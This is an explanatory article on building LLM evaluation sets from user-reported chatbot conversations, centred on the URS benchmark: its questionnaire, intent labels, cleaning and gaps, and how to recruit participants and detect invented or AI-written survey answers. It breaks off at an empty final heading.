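# Building LLM evaluation sets from use cases that users report in questionnaires

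## What a user-reported evaluation set is

A user-reported evaluation set is a collection of test questions for large language models that users supply from their own past conversations with chatbots. Researchers collect these conversations through a questionnaire, clean the submissions, and put the questions to the models they want to compare. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) presents one such set, User Reported Scenarios (URS), with 1,846 cases from 712 people in 23 countries.

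An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test items on which researchers score language models. It has to be fixed because researchers can't fairly compare models tested on different items. An evaluation set combined with a scoring method is a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also ask what phenomenon the scores represent. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer is marked correct if it exactly matches the stored answer.

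Exact matching works only when a question has a single right answer, so it can't score responses to a request like one URS participant's, for a good English name for a cat. For such items, researchers either ask people to rate the answers or use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. URS used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its judge. The judge received the question, what the user had wanted, five criteria suited to that kind of request, the answer under test, and a reference answer that the instructions set at 8 points. It was told to compare the two answers, score the tested answer on each criterion from 1 to 10, reconsider whether that answer met the user's need, and then give a final score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may favour answers that resemble its own.

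Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they sampled, LLM judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Some benchmarks used more than one method, and the sample ends in 2024. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare models.

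### What ability scores leave open

Many of the best-known benchmarks test an ability, such as school knowledge, mathematics or coding. Someone who wants a chatbot to write letters and plan trips learns little from them. Wang and colleagues object that a model can do well on a task without anyone knowing whether users want it done. They add that a single request often draws on several abilities. Travel advice may require planning, tailoring to the traveller and calls to outside software, and there is no obvious way to combine separate scores for these abilities into a score for the advice.

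Even within a single subject, test items can also differ from what people ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations and found that the benchmarks leaned towards science and fact lookup, while users wanted broader knowledge they could apply. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler problem with AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

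Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, treats validity as a property of how people interpret a test's scores, not of the test itself. A score on mathematics word problems can therefore be good evidence of how well a model solves word problems but weak evidence of how useful it is. It is presumably some evidence of usefulness, since a model that cannot add will fail a user who wants a budget checked. Finding out how much takes further evidence, which can come from testing the model on tasks that users have wanted done.

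### Invented questions and asked questions

People suspected before chatbots existed that questions invented for a test differ from those users ask. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering track to TREC, its series of text-search evaluations. According to NIST's *TREC-8 (1999) QA Data*, participants and NIST's own assessors supplied most of the 200 questions in the first round, TREC-8. The next round, TREC-9, drew on the logs of an encyclopedia and a search engine. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, reports that the best systems answered about 70% of the questions in TREC-8 and about 65% in TREC-9, and calls the second task considerably harder because the questions came from actual users. Systems had improved between the rounds, so the five-point drop understates the difference in difficulty. Only one system reached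 65% in TREC-9; the next best answered about 42%, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC-9 Question Answering Track* (2001).

Later researchers went back to invented questions, largely because they needed so many. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set from 2016, annotators read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions about it, often borrowing its words. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) started instead from queries that people had typed into Google. It kept only queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short time. Most of the questions that the filters removed began with "how to". The resulting set is far from a representative sample of what people ask Google.

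Whether the people who write the questions already know the answers can change which system scores higher. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) compared BM25, a standard method that finds passages by matching words, with their own system, which learns which passages suit which questions. The learned system scored higher on three sets whose askers did not know the answer, by 6.8 points on Natural Questions, 8.8 on CuratedTrec and 18.7 on WebQuestions. BM25 scored higher on two sets whose writers did know it, by 2.1 points on the quiz questions of TriviaQA and by 13 on SQuAD. The gap on SQuAD's development portion was only 1.6 points, and Lee and colleagues attribute the learned system's later drop to the set's narrow base of 536 documents. Still, anyone who had tested on SQuAD alone would have picked the worse system for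 people who are looking something up.

Who asks the questions matters, as well as what need they reflect. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) discusses VQA, a set of more than 750,000 questions about images, created partly to help blind people. Sighted crowdworkers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot". Another project collected questions from blind people. These were more conversational, 21% of them required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Systems built for VQA performed poorly on them.

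Readers can apparently detect some of this. *MoNaCo* (2025), which introduces a newer set of complex questions, asked 18 graduate students to guess whether an expert, a user or a machine had written each question. The students attributed 13% of the Natural Questions sample to experts, compared with 49% for MoNaCo, although MoNaCo's questions were also meant to be natural.

### The definition

A use case here is one occasion when a person used a chatbot for their own purpose, recorded as a conversation. If a thousand people each have an article summarised, that makes a thousand use cases. The term often has a wider meaning. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a combination of task, domain and language, so summarising English news would be a single use case however many people did it.

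A user-reported case is a use case that the user chose and submitted through a questionnaire. The conversation must have taken place for some purpose of the user's own, apart from the survey, and a record of it must exist. A case also contains more than the test item taken from it. Wang and colleagues asked for complete conversations and then extracted the initial valid question from each.

Five kinds of evaluation item are alternatives to the user-reported case, and they differ in who chose the item, who wrote it and whether anyone needed the answer.

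| Kind of item | Who chose it | Who wrote it | Did anyone need the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-reported | The user, from past conversations | The user, or someone the user copied | Yes, if the report is honest |
| Expert-written | The specialist or annotator | The specialist or annotator | No |
| Synthetic | The researchers, by prompting and filtering | A language model | No |
| Platform log | The operator or researchers, by sampling and filtering | The user | Usually, though some people are only trying the chatbot out |
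| Public chat collection | The user, by making the chat public, and then the researchers | The user | Usually, though some chats are for show |
| Donated | The researchers, from a full history the user handed over | The user | Usually |

An expert-written item is a question that a specialist or annotator wrote for the test. MT Bench has 80 of them, and 50 annotators wrote the tasks in TencentLLMEval. A synthetic item is written by a language model, which makes it cheap to produce but gives it a different style from human writing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that 29.0% of the humans' turns were short, against 1.0% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many benchmarks mix their sources. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks included new handcrafted items, 42.6% reused data from other benchmarks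 and 31.2% included items from language models.

A platform log is the record of conversations kept by the company or website that runs a chatbot. WildBench took its 1,024 questions from ChatGPT logs. Wang and colleagues call their data "self-reported logs", which is a little confusing because no chatbot operator supplied it. A public chat collection gathers conversations that users have shared openly, and *ShareChat* (2025) is a recent example.

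Data donation, in which users export their whole chat history and give it to researchers, is the method most similar to the questionnaire. Both can draw on the same conversations, written by the same person for the same reasons, but they differ in who selects them. A user with 400 conversations would donate all of them, including the embarrassing and dull ones, and the researchers would choose which to use. In a questionnaire, the same user would choose perhaps five to submit, and nobody else would learn what the other 395 were about.

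### Hard cases

A workable test is whether the conversation would have happened without the survey. Suppose a participant has used a chatbot only twice, but the form requires five cases. They open a new chat, ask for the capital of Peru, and submit the link. The conversation is real, but it fails the definition because its only purpose was to complete the survey. Like expert-written items, the question was made up for the evaluation.

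A question that a user remembers and rewords for the form is a more awkward case. Wang and colleagues recommended a link to the original conversation but also let participants type in the question and answer by hand, and people who type from memory are likely to tidy up the wording. It seems fair to accept such a case as evidence of what people want from chatbots, but not of how they ask. The wording affects scores because, as Bean and colleagues note, models are sensitive to small variations in a prompt. TREC-9 also accepted reworded questions, on a larger scale, because its organisers found too few well-formed ones in the logs. NIST's *Source of Questions* lists 186 literal questions, 314 that grew out of log entries and 193 rewordings, so only about a quarter of the "actual users' questions" were in the users' own words.

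A question that someone copied from a textbook because they were stuck on it still counts as a user-reported case. The user had a purpose and chose the item, and the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the text. People often paste other people's text into chatbots. One URS case, for example, consists of a news report about basketball with a request to rephrase it. Another asks how many ways there are to climb n stairs in steps of one or two, which reads like a stock programming exercise. A model's training data may contain such an exercise and its solution, in which case a good score may reflect memory more than skill.

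The last case, a conversation that someone holds during a paid session, isn't a user-reported case, because the session brought the conversation about. This is true even if participants bring their own problems, though the result may be excellent test material. If the researchers also supply the goal, the wording can be unnatural. De Vries and colleagues give an example from MultiWOZ, a set of reservation dialogues whose participants followed a script: one of them typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would say "Chinese restaurant". Payment alone doesn't disqualify a conversation. URS participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys, were paid for reporting conversations, not for having them. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft a client's letter is also being paid at the time, but the letter qualifies because the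 need for it came from the job.

### From questionnaire to score

To make a benchmark out of such cases, researchers ask for them, recruit people to supply them, remove duplicates, screen out low-quality items, check for personal information and score models on what remains. At each step they have to choose a definition, and their choice affects the finished test. If two people both ask what bitcoin is, the second question may be a duplicate, or it may show that many people want to know. A vague, misspelt request may come from a careless participant or from someone who always writes to chatbots that way. An email that a user pasted in for editing can name its sender, its recipient and a colleague who doesn't know about the survey. Wang and colleagues ended up with 1,846 cases and scored ten chatbot services on 1,024 of them.

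## The questionnaire and the dataset it produced

### What participants filled in

Wang and colleagues collected the URS cases in February 2024 with a questionnaire in English and Mandarin Chinese, distributed through an online recruitment platform. The April 2024 version of their paper, *A User-Centric Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, reproduces the form in an appendix. The form opens with a notice that the researchers may publicly release the reported conversations for research, so participants chose their cases knowing that strangers might read them. In the notice, the researchers also ask people to leave out personal information and promise a second check.

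The researchers then asked each person for five to ten "distinct real use cases". For each case, participants named the chatbot service, supplied the question and the system's output, stated their intent, and rated the problem's difficulty and their satisfaction with the output. The researchers recommended sending a link to the conversation. Participants who typed a case in instead had to follow a template with one slot for a question and one for an answer, so they probably reduced long conversations to a single exchange.

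The word "distinct" also affects which use cases people report. Someone who has a chatbot translate emails every morning, and who once asked it for a soup recipe, would reasonably report one translation and one recipe. This makes the test set more varied, but the number of cases of each kind is then a poor measure of how often people make that kind of request.

Participants could also choose to share their age group, profession and location (taken from their internet address). Other questions covered which services they had used, how often, and how satisfied they generally were with chatbots for each intent. The form therefore produced satisfaction ratings for both particular answers and whole categories of use. Only 420 of the 712 participants gave the general ratings.

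### The intent labels

The list of intents comes from an earlier survey by an overlapping group. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, started from a list that other researchers had derived from logs of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. To see whether it suited chatbots in general, three annotators applied it to 50 English conversations from ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations. They labelled 10 separately and compared notes, worked through 20 together, and labelled the last 20 separately. They then added creativity, advice and use through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and merged "learning" into fact-finding and problem-solving.

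Fifty conversations is a small sample for a list meant to cover everything people do with chatbots. If a kind of use made up 2% of all conversations, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). Wang, Ma and colleagues then surveyed 411 people, none of whom named a valid use outside the list. This is some evidence that the list is complete, although respondents who had just read its seven options may not have tried hard to think of others.

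The project's GitHub page, *User-Centric Evaluation of LLMs*, describes the seven intents and gives examples in Chinese. The table below translates one example per intent and adds the number of cases Wang and colleagues scored in the April version.

| Intent | What it covers | Example | Scored cases, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve Professional Problem | Answers and explanations in programming, the sciences and the humanities | How to test the viscosity of a pure fluid | 379 |
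| Factual QA | Quick access to facts | How many litres there are in a gallon | 259 |
| Ask for Advice | Career and personal advice, gifts, schedules, travel plans | How to improve English listening quickly | 116 |
| Seek Creativity | Brainstorming and new ideas | Three slogans for a fresh-food supermarket | 86 |
| Leisure | Film and music recommendations, games, entertainment | A joke about programmers | 83 |
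| Text Assistant | Summarising, translating, editing and writing text | A New Year message to a boss | 82 |
| Use through API | Access through a programming interface; testing what models can do | An MBTI personality test | 26 |

Problem-solving and factual questions make up 62% of these scored cases and Text Assistant only 8%, although text assistance was among the three most widely used intents in the survey by Wang, Ma and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey counted people who had ever used a chatbot that way. But the URS form probably contributed to the gap. A request to improve an email usually includes the email, which people may be less willing to publish than a question about gallons.

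"Use through API" fits the list poorly because it describes how people reached the model, while the other labels describe what they wanted. The version that Wang and colleagues published in November 2024 has only the other six intents. Both versions count 1,846 cases in total, so the researchers presumably moved the API cases to other intents. The scored subset also suggests this, since it shrank by only seven cases, from 1,031 to 1,024, though 26 had carried the API label. (The published counts by intent add up to 1,030, not 1,031.) If the researchers did move those cases, they chose the new labels themselves, replacing the participants' own. The GitHub page still has the seven intents and the 1,031 cases.

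The remaining boundaries between intents are blurry too. The earlier survey put travel plans under advice and trip recommendations under leisure. The URS description of leisure no longer mentions trips, which removes that overlap, but others remain. In one Chinese case on the GitHub page, the user asks how to get rich. The case is labeled Seek Creativity, though many people would have called it a request for advice. The label matters because Wang and colleagues chose the judge's five criteria by intent. For advice, the judge must consider whether a suggestion is feasible and takes account of risks. Creativity has no such criterion, so an imaginative but ruinous investment plan would lose fewer points under Seek Creativity than under advice.

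### From conversation to test item

To clean the submissions, Wang and colleagues checked their format, removed repeats from the same participant and extracted the first valid question from each conversation. A third party then reviewed the material by hand for quality, harmful content and personal information.

Removing duplicate conversations before extracting questions can leave duplicate test items. If two conversations open with the same question and then go in different directions, a comparison of whole conversations would keep both, and extraction would then produce identical items unless the reviewers noticed. Deciding which question is the first "valid" one also takes some judgement. If a user opens with "hello", the first valid question is obviously in a later message. If the user pastes a tenancy agreement and asks in the next message whether the landlord can keep the deposit,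 the question is easy to find but useless without the message before it.

The remaining dataset contains 1,014 cases in English and 832 in Chinese. The questions average 29.65 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 22 words in English. Their lengths may vary widely, since the set contains both one-line questions and pasted articles.

The cases come from 15 services, but Wang and colleagues attribute 82% of them to ChatGPT (809 of 993 English entries and 818 of 994 Chinese ones). Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, is second in English with 69 entries, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot is second in Chinese with 61. URS therefore largely records what people used ChatGPT for up to early 2024. Users who had found ChatGPT useless for some task had probably stopped asking it to do that task, so such requests would be scarce in the set even if users badly wanted them met.

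### The missing cases

Wang and colleagues asked each of their 712 participants for five to ten cases, which would have produced between 3,560 and 7,120 in total. They kept 1,846, about 2.6 per person, which is 48% to 74% fewer than they requested. They report no count for any cleaning step.

Many participants may have stopped early. Reporting ten cases meant answering fifty questions, ten of which required finding an old conversation and copying it or making a link. The survey by Wang, Ma and colleagues had only 12 questions and took five to ten minutes. Alternatively, participants may have sent thousands of cases, and the cleaning removed most of them.

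The two columns in the breakdown by service add up to 1,987, which is 141 more than the finished dataset. If those were the submissions before the last stages of cleaning, the later steps removed only about 7%, and participants had sent in fewer than three cases each on average. The split by language doesn't fit this explanation neatly. The English column is 21 short of the 1,014 English cases, while the Chinese column exceeds the 832 Chinese cases by 162. Some of the English shortfall could be conversations without a named service, since Wang and colleagues write that most conversations came with one, which implies that some did not. The columns may also follow the language of the form, in which case an English question on a Chinese form would count as Chinese. Neither possibility explains why the total is above 1,846, but participants naming more than one service for the same question could,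 if the form allowed that.

The April version has the same total and breakdown, and the GitHub page repeats the figure of 712 participants without giving cleaning counts, so neither resolves the question.

Another possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the 420 people who rated their general satisfaction reported no conversations. The other 292 would then have supplied all 1,846 cases, about 6.3 each, which is within the range that the researchers asked for. The earlier survey had collected similar general ratings, without conversations, from a similar number of people. But neither paper describes two groups of participants, and the general ratings were part of the same URS form as the cases. The 420 may simply be the participants who answered that part.

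If cleaning discarded half the submissions or more, the researchers' definitions of a repeat and a valid question shaped the dataset heavily. If people stopped after two or three cases, the dataset consists of whatever came to mind first. The number of contributors also affects how well the 1,846 cases represent users in general, because one person's cases tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's cases are. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the dataset would be equivalent to about 1,590 independent cases if it came from 712 contributors, and about 1,200 if it came from 292.

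### What goes when the later turns go

Keeping only the first valid question loses nothing when the user asks "how many litres are there in a gallon", but in many other conversations the first request is only a step towards what the user wants.

*Relying on LLMs* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer science students, describes two who wanted a chatbot to write their essays. One had found that asking for a whole essay at once produced more problems to fix, and the other was happier with the results of working in stages. Both therefore asked for an outline, revised it, and then asked the chatbot to write the full essay from it. If either student had submitted that conversation to URS, the test item would have been the request for an outline. A model that writes good outlines but bad essays would do well on it. The student's satisfaction rating would also be misleading, because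 the student would presumably be rating the essay.

When programming, six of the students in the same study copied generated code straight into their projects and ran it. If it failed, they pasted the error message into the conversation, and they repeated this until the code worked. The first question from such a conversation tests whether a model can start the task, but not how well it repairs its own mistakes, which took up much of these students' time.

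For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,155 conversations, with a median of eight messages counting both sides, and labelled the purpose of each user message. Opening requests made up 25.2% of user messages, while 57.0% extended or built on an earlier task and 12.5% were completely new requests within the same conversation. The URS rule would discard about three-quarters of these users' messages, including some separate use cases. But ThoughtTrace conversations are probably near the upper end in length, because participants were given ten minutes to spend on each task. In WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of chatbot logs, more than 60% of conversations consist of one message and one reply. If the use cases people reported resembled those conversations, the rule would leave most of them intact.

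*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* gives some idea of how hard the discarded part can be. It tests whether models can use outside software when requests are compound, the user's intent is spread over several messages, and tasks are mixed with small talk. None of the 57 models scored above 15% accuracy. Scattered intent is one of the difficulties the test was built to capture, but the low scores can't be attributed to it alone because the test combines all three.

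A related problem, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that in a few cases a tested model asked the user for more detail instead of answering. A judge that sees only one exchange may count this as a failure, though the model might have helped the user once they replied. When a request is vague, judging only one exchange can favour a model that guesses what the user meant over one that asks.

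A good reason to accept these losses is that the opening question is the only part of the conversation that every model can receive on equal terms. The later messages respond to what the original chatbot wrote. If a student's second message reports an error about a missing variable, it makes no sense as a reply to a new model whose code has no such error. Researchers could show the new model the old conversation and have it write only the last reply, but that would test how well it continues another model's work. They could also have a language model play the user, but simulated customers write differently from real ones, as section 1 described. An easier improvement would be to ask participants to restate, in one message, what they had wanted by the end. That would recover the essay request, but the restated question would be one that nobody had typed to a chatbot.

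### Collecting conversations in a session

Researchers can also collect conversations without a form. Lin and colleagues met individually with 16 students for about an hour and a half each and paid them 50 yuan. The students listed the situations in which they used chatbots and what they wanted in each. They then searched their recent chat histories for a conversation matching each intent and copied the prompts and outputs into a Word document. This produced 50 logs, with at most five from any one student. The logs still meet the definition of a use case because the students had held the conversations for their own reasons before the session.

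URS participants picked a case and then labelled it, while these students named an intent and then looked for a log that illustrated it. Each intent that a student named is therefore represented once, however often it came up, so the 13 logs about writing and 13 about programming don't show that the students did equal amounts of both.

The students also annotated the chatbot's answers, marking which parts they had copied and which they had used to help them think, and explaining why. Four of the five students who used chatbots to solve quizzes admitted that they copied the answers when a deadline was close. With more time, all five preferred to understand the reasoning. The same typed question can come from someone who needs a correct answer in the next ten minutes or from someone preparing for an exam they must take without a chatbot. In URS, both questions would have the intent label "Solve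 Professional Problem", and the judge would apply the same criteria to both. With the annotation, an evaluator could reward a bare answer in one case and a worked explanation in the other.

Sixteen sessions of an hour and a half produced 50 logs in 24 hours. At that rate, collecting 1,846 logs would take nearly 900 hours. It could take less time, because much of each session went on interviews that an evaluation set wouldn't need, but it would still be far more work for the researchers than sending out a form.

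Jin and colleagues collected a large set of new conversations rather than past ones. They recruited 1,058 people on Prolific and asked each to complete two everyday tasks of their own choosing on the researchers' chat website. Each participant talked to one of 20 models without knowing which. As they chatted, participants wrote private notes, hidden from the model, about why they had sent each message and what they thought of each reply, for a total of 10,174 notes. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations, which is consistent with the minimum of 2,116 for two tasks per person. Jin and colleagues discarded very little, though, like Wang and colleagues, they don't say exactly how much.

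These conversations aren't user-reported cases, because participants had them for the study. Participants had to think of a task on the spot, and the instructions may have influenced their choice. The tutorial used planning a trip as its example, and the most common broad topic in the data was culture and lifestyle, which includes travel. People may ask about travel that much anyway, but a study of conversations they had already had would not raise this doubt.

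The notes do record what users thought and felt during a conversation, which is usually lost by the time anyone fills in a questionnaire. In one conversation, a user asks a seemingly routine question about preparing for a trip, but the note shows that they are anxious and inexperienced at international travel. The chatbot replies with a standard checklist. In the note, the user complains that the checklist is generic and overlooks the conference they are travelling for, but their next message only asks for a structured breakdown. The opening question alone would make a poor test of whether a model can help this person, and even the full transcript leaves out the complaint.

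Users often seem to leave their thoughts out of their messages. Jin and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how fully a user's message covered the thoughts behind it. Messages averaged 3.22 for the user's reasons and only 2.00 for their reaction to the previous reply. Three leading models tried to infer users' notes on their thoughts from the conversations, and on a similar scale their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations, so researchers who work from transcripts alone would miss more than half of the complaints. The URS form captures dissatisfaction better than a transcript because it includes a direct question about whether the output satisfied the user.

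Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they will have to explain themselves in notes may form clearer intentions, or stronger opinions, than they otherwise would. URS participants did not expect to explain themselves during the conversation, but they had to reconstruct their intent afterwards and fit it into one of a few categories. A form could combine the two approaches by asking for an old conversation and adding two open questions about what the user needed and what they did with the answer. That would still rely on memory and make an already long form longer.

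## Recruiting participants and detecting invented cases

Respondents to a questionnaire about past conversations with LLMs must have had such conversations and be willing to look them up. Wang and colleagues recruited them on Prolific, X (formerly Twitter) and WeChat Moments, the feed where users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat post for their contacts. These channels reach different people and give researchers different amounts of control over who answers.

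### Paid panels and open links

On a crowdsourcing platform such as Prolific, researchers post a study with its pay and expected length, and registered members decide whether to take it. Researchers can limit a study to certain countries or ages and set a minimum approval rate, the share of a person's past submissions that other researchers accepted. A high minimum keeps out people with poor records, but it also favours people who take many surveys. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), says its network has more than 200,000 people, who are a small and self-selected fraction of chatbot users.

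Wang and colleagues did not filter participants on any attribute, because they thought filtering could introduce bias. That is a good reason not to filter by age or country, but a weaker reason to admit people with low approval rates or people who have never used a chatbot. Someone who had never used one could only have completed the questionnaire by inventing conversations, though the study's description presumably deterred most of these people.

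A social media post is free and reaches the researchers' own contacts and anyone who sees it reshared. Most of the URS researchers worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so their WeChat contacts probably included many students and academics. Wang and colleagues recruited mainly through the crowdsourcing platform, but they don't say how many participants came from each channel. They mention payment only for crowdworkers, so participants recruited through X or WeChat were probably unpaid. Unpaid volunteers have less reason to cheat, especially if they know the researcher.

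This advantage disappears if the link reaches people who think they can profit from it, and researchers can quickly lose track of a link. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish study, researchers asked 15 Instagram accounts to share their survey, and 101 accounts eventually passed it on. The researchers therefore could not establish how many people had seen the survey or how many answers each account had brought in. In *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, a team promoted a survey through professional and social media networks in September 2025 and expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

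### What ten minutes' pay allows

Wang and colleagues paid each participant £1.50, enough for ten minutes at Prolific's recommended rate of £9 an hour. Someone who reported five cases in that time had two minutes for each, and someone who reported ten had one. For each case, they had to find an old conversation, check it for anything private, copy it or make a link, and say which chatbot they had used and what they had wanted from it. If each case took three minutes, which seems quick, someone who reported five would have earned £6 an hour, and someone who reported ten £3.

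Wang and colleagues call the ten minutes an average, so they may have measured it. If so, participants spent just under four minutes per case, since the finished dataset has 2.6 cases per person. This fits the explanation in section 2 that many people stopped after two or three cases.

Participants appear to have been paid the same amount however many cases they sent. They therefore had no financial reason to report more than the minimum the form would accept, and good reason to choose whatever was quickest to copy. For someone with a long chat history, that would be a recent, short conversation, and inventing one would save almost no time. People who have used a chatbot only once or twice, or whose conversations are too private to publish, would be more tempted to invent cases if they believed they had to fill five slots to be paid. They could fill a slot in under a minute with a question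 like the one about Peru's capital in section 1.

### Genuine participants and genuine cases

A genuine participant is a real person who answers for themselves, takes part only once and is who they claim to be. A genuine case, by the test in section 1, is a conversation that would have happened without the survey. A retired teacher who reports two real conversations and makes up three more is a genuine participant with three invented cases. Someone who signs up under two names and reports different real conversations under each is not a genuine participant, but all of those conversations can still be used for testing.

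Misrepresentation of this kind is common enough to support a trade. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found people on Facebook buying and selling worker identification numbers for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform. Litman also found that many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who knew little or no English and were taking surveys for money. Such people may use a chatbot every day and have plenty of real conversations to report. Including them would undermine a statement such as "712 participants from 23 countries" more than it would undermine the test questions. An invented case leaves the count of people correct but adds a question to the test that nobody needed answered.

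Wang and colleagues used one attention check, which they call an anchor question. It asked participants to select specified options, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who didn't, treating them as malicious. They don't report how many people failed. Such a check excludes people who aren't reading, and occasionally an honest person who clicks the wrong box, but it can't detect someone who reads the instructions carefully and makes up five conversations.

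The third party who reviewed the cases by hand would also have struggled to detect invented questions, because they can look exactly like real ones. Some of the published examples are so specific that they seem unlikely to have been invented. One user asked how long vegan blueberry croissants keep once baked from frozen. Another wanted a message to a boss for the Year of the Dragon, which began on 10 February 2024, the month of the survey. But "Tell me what bitcoin is" could have come from someone who was curious or from someone who just needed to fill in an answer.

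### AI-written answers in an ordinary survey

Most research on dishonest survey-taking since 2023 has been about people who have a chatbot write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often this happens and tried to reduce it. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 US adults, all with approval rates above 98%, for a survey about drones and privacy. The survey had multiple-choice and open-ended questions and paid $1.25 for five minutes or $2.50 for ten.

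While participants worked, software recorded their typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. Xu and Malkin then flagged anyone who copied text out of the survey and pasted outside text in, anyone who pasted into the survey at least once for every open question, and anyone who admitted to using AI.

| Survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes (baseline) | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
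| Five minutes (baseline) | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged differently |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the baseline survey also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. No Prolific participants had closely related addresses.

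In the other comparisons on Prolific, four people used AI in the baseline survey, one in the longer survey and none in the survey that asked people not to use it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xu and Malkin had expected a longer survey to encourage AI use and found no sign that it did, but their longer survey was still short, at ten minutes. They still recommend asking people not to use AI, because the request takes almost no effort and makes the researchers' expectations clear.

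Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced AI use without producing good answers. Xu and Malkin classed 29.4% of the responses as low quality because people answered open questions with "yes" or "no" or wrote something unrelated. Since the usual rules depend on pasting, the researchers had to judge these responses individually. The 27.5% is therefore a rough minimum, and subtracting it from 83.7% would not reliably measure the improvement.

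Only 67.4% of the flagged participants answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. This seems odd, because the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right. They suggest that people who used AI for the open questions clicked through the multiple-choice ones themselves, without paying attention. However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific (counts calculated from the percentages), so the gap may be due to the platforms as much as to the use of AI.

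Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of who had used AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using it, including the four people flagged in the baseline survey. Two researchers who read the answers thought that 11 of the flagged participants had written their own, and suspected six people whom the rules had not flagged. Response times were also inconclusive. The flagged participants took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, but the difference was not significant.

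The estimate depends heavily on the choice of rule. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of their responses, but considered a single one weak evidence because people copy text for many reasons.

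### When pasting is the task

In a study like URS, each case requires either a link or the text of a conversation, so honest participants have to paste at least once per case. Xu and Malkin's rule about pasting into every open question would have flagged nearly all of them. Switching tabs is no better as a sign of an invented case, because participants have to go to another tab to find their old conversations.

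Machine-like prose is just as uninformative about whether a case was invented, since a chatbot writes half of every conversation. Even the user's question, which a person normally writes, can contain such prose in a real case, because people paste in AI-written drafts to have them improved, and some ask one chatbot to write a prompt for another. An evaluator who removed every question that seemed machine-written would lose these real uses along with the invented ones.

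A few signs do carry over. Honest participants have little reason to copy the questionnaire's instructions, so someone who does may be asking a chatbot to make up five use cases, although they may also be having the instructions translated. Researchers can also check for AI-written replies to questions that participants should answer in their own words, such as the open questions suggested at the end of section 2 about what the user needed and what they did with the answer. An AI-written reply would not prove that a case was invented, but it would give researchers a reason to look at the case more closely.

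Xu and Malkin's question about whether participants had used AI would need rewording, because everyone in this kind of study has. It should instead ask whether they held any of the conversations in order to complete the survey. As in the original, researchers should promise that the answer won't affect payment. Judging by the Prolific participants, few people would admit it, but those who did would save the researchers some work.

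All of these checks are weak against a participant who opens a new chat and asks a question just to have a case to report. The conversation is real, the question is in the participant's own words, and the chatbot wrote the answer, but the text doesn't show when or why the conversation took place.

How much invented cases harm the test depends on what people invent. Someone in a hurry will probably choose an easy factual question, which most models answer well. Many such questions would raise every model's score and shrink the differences between models. If participants ask a chatbot for ideas instead, the test will contain synthetic items mislabeled as real use cases, probably with little variety. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 participants.

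### Automated respondents

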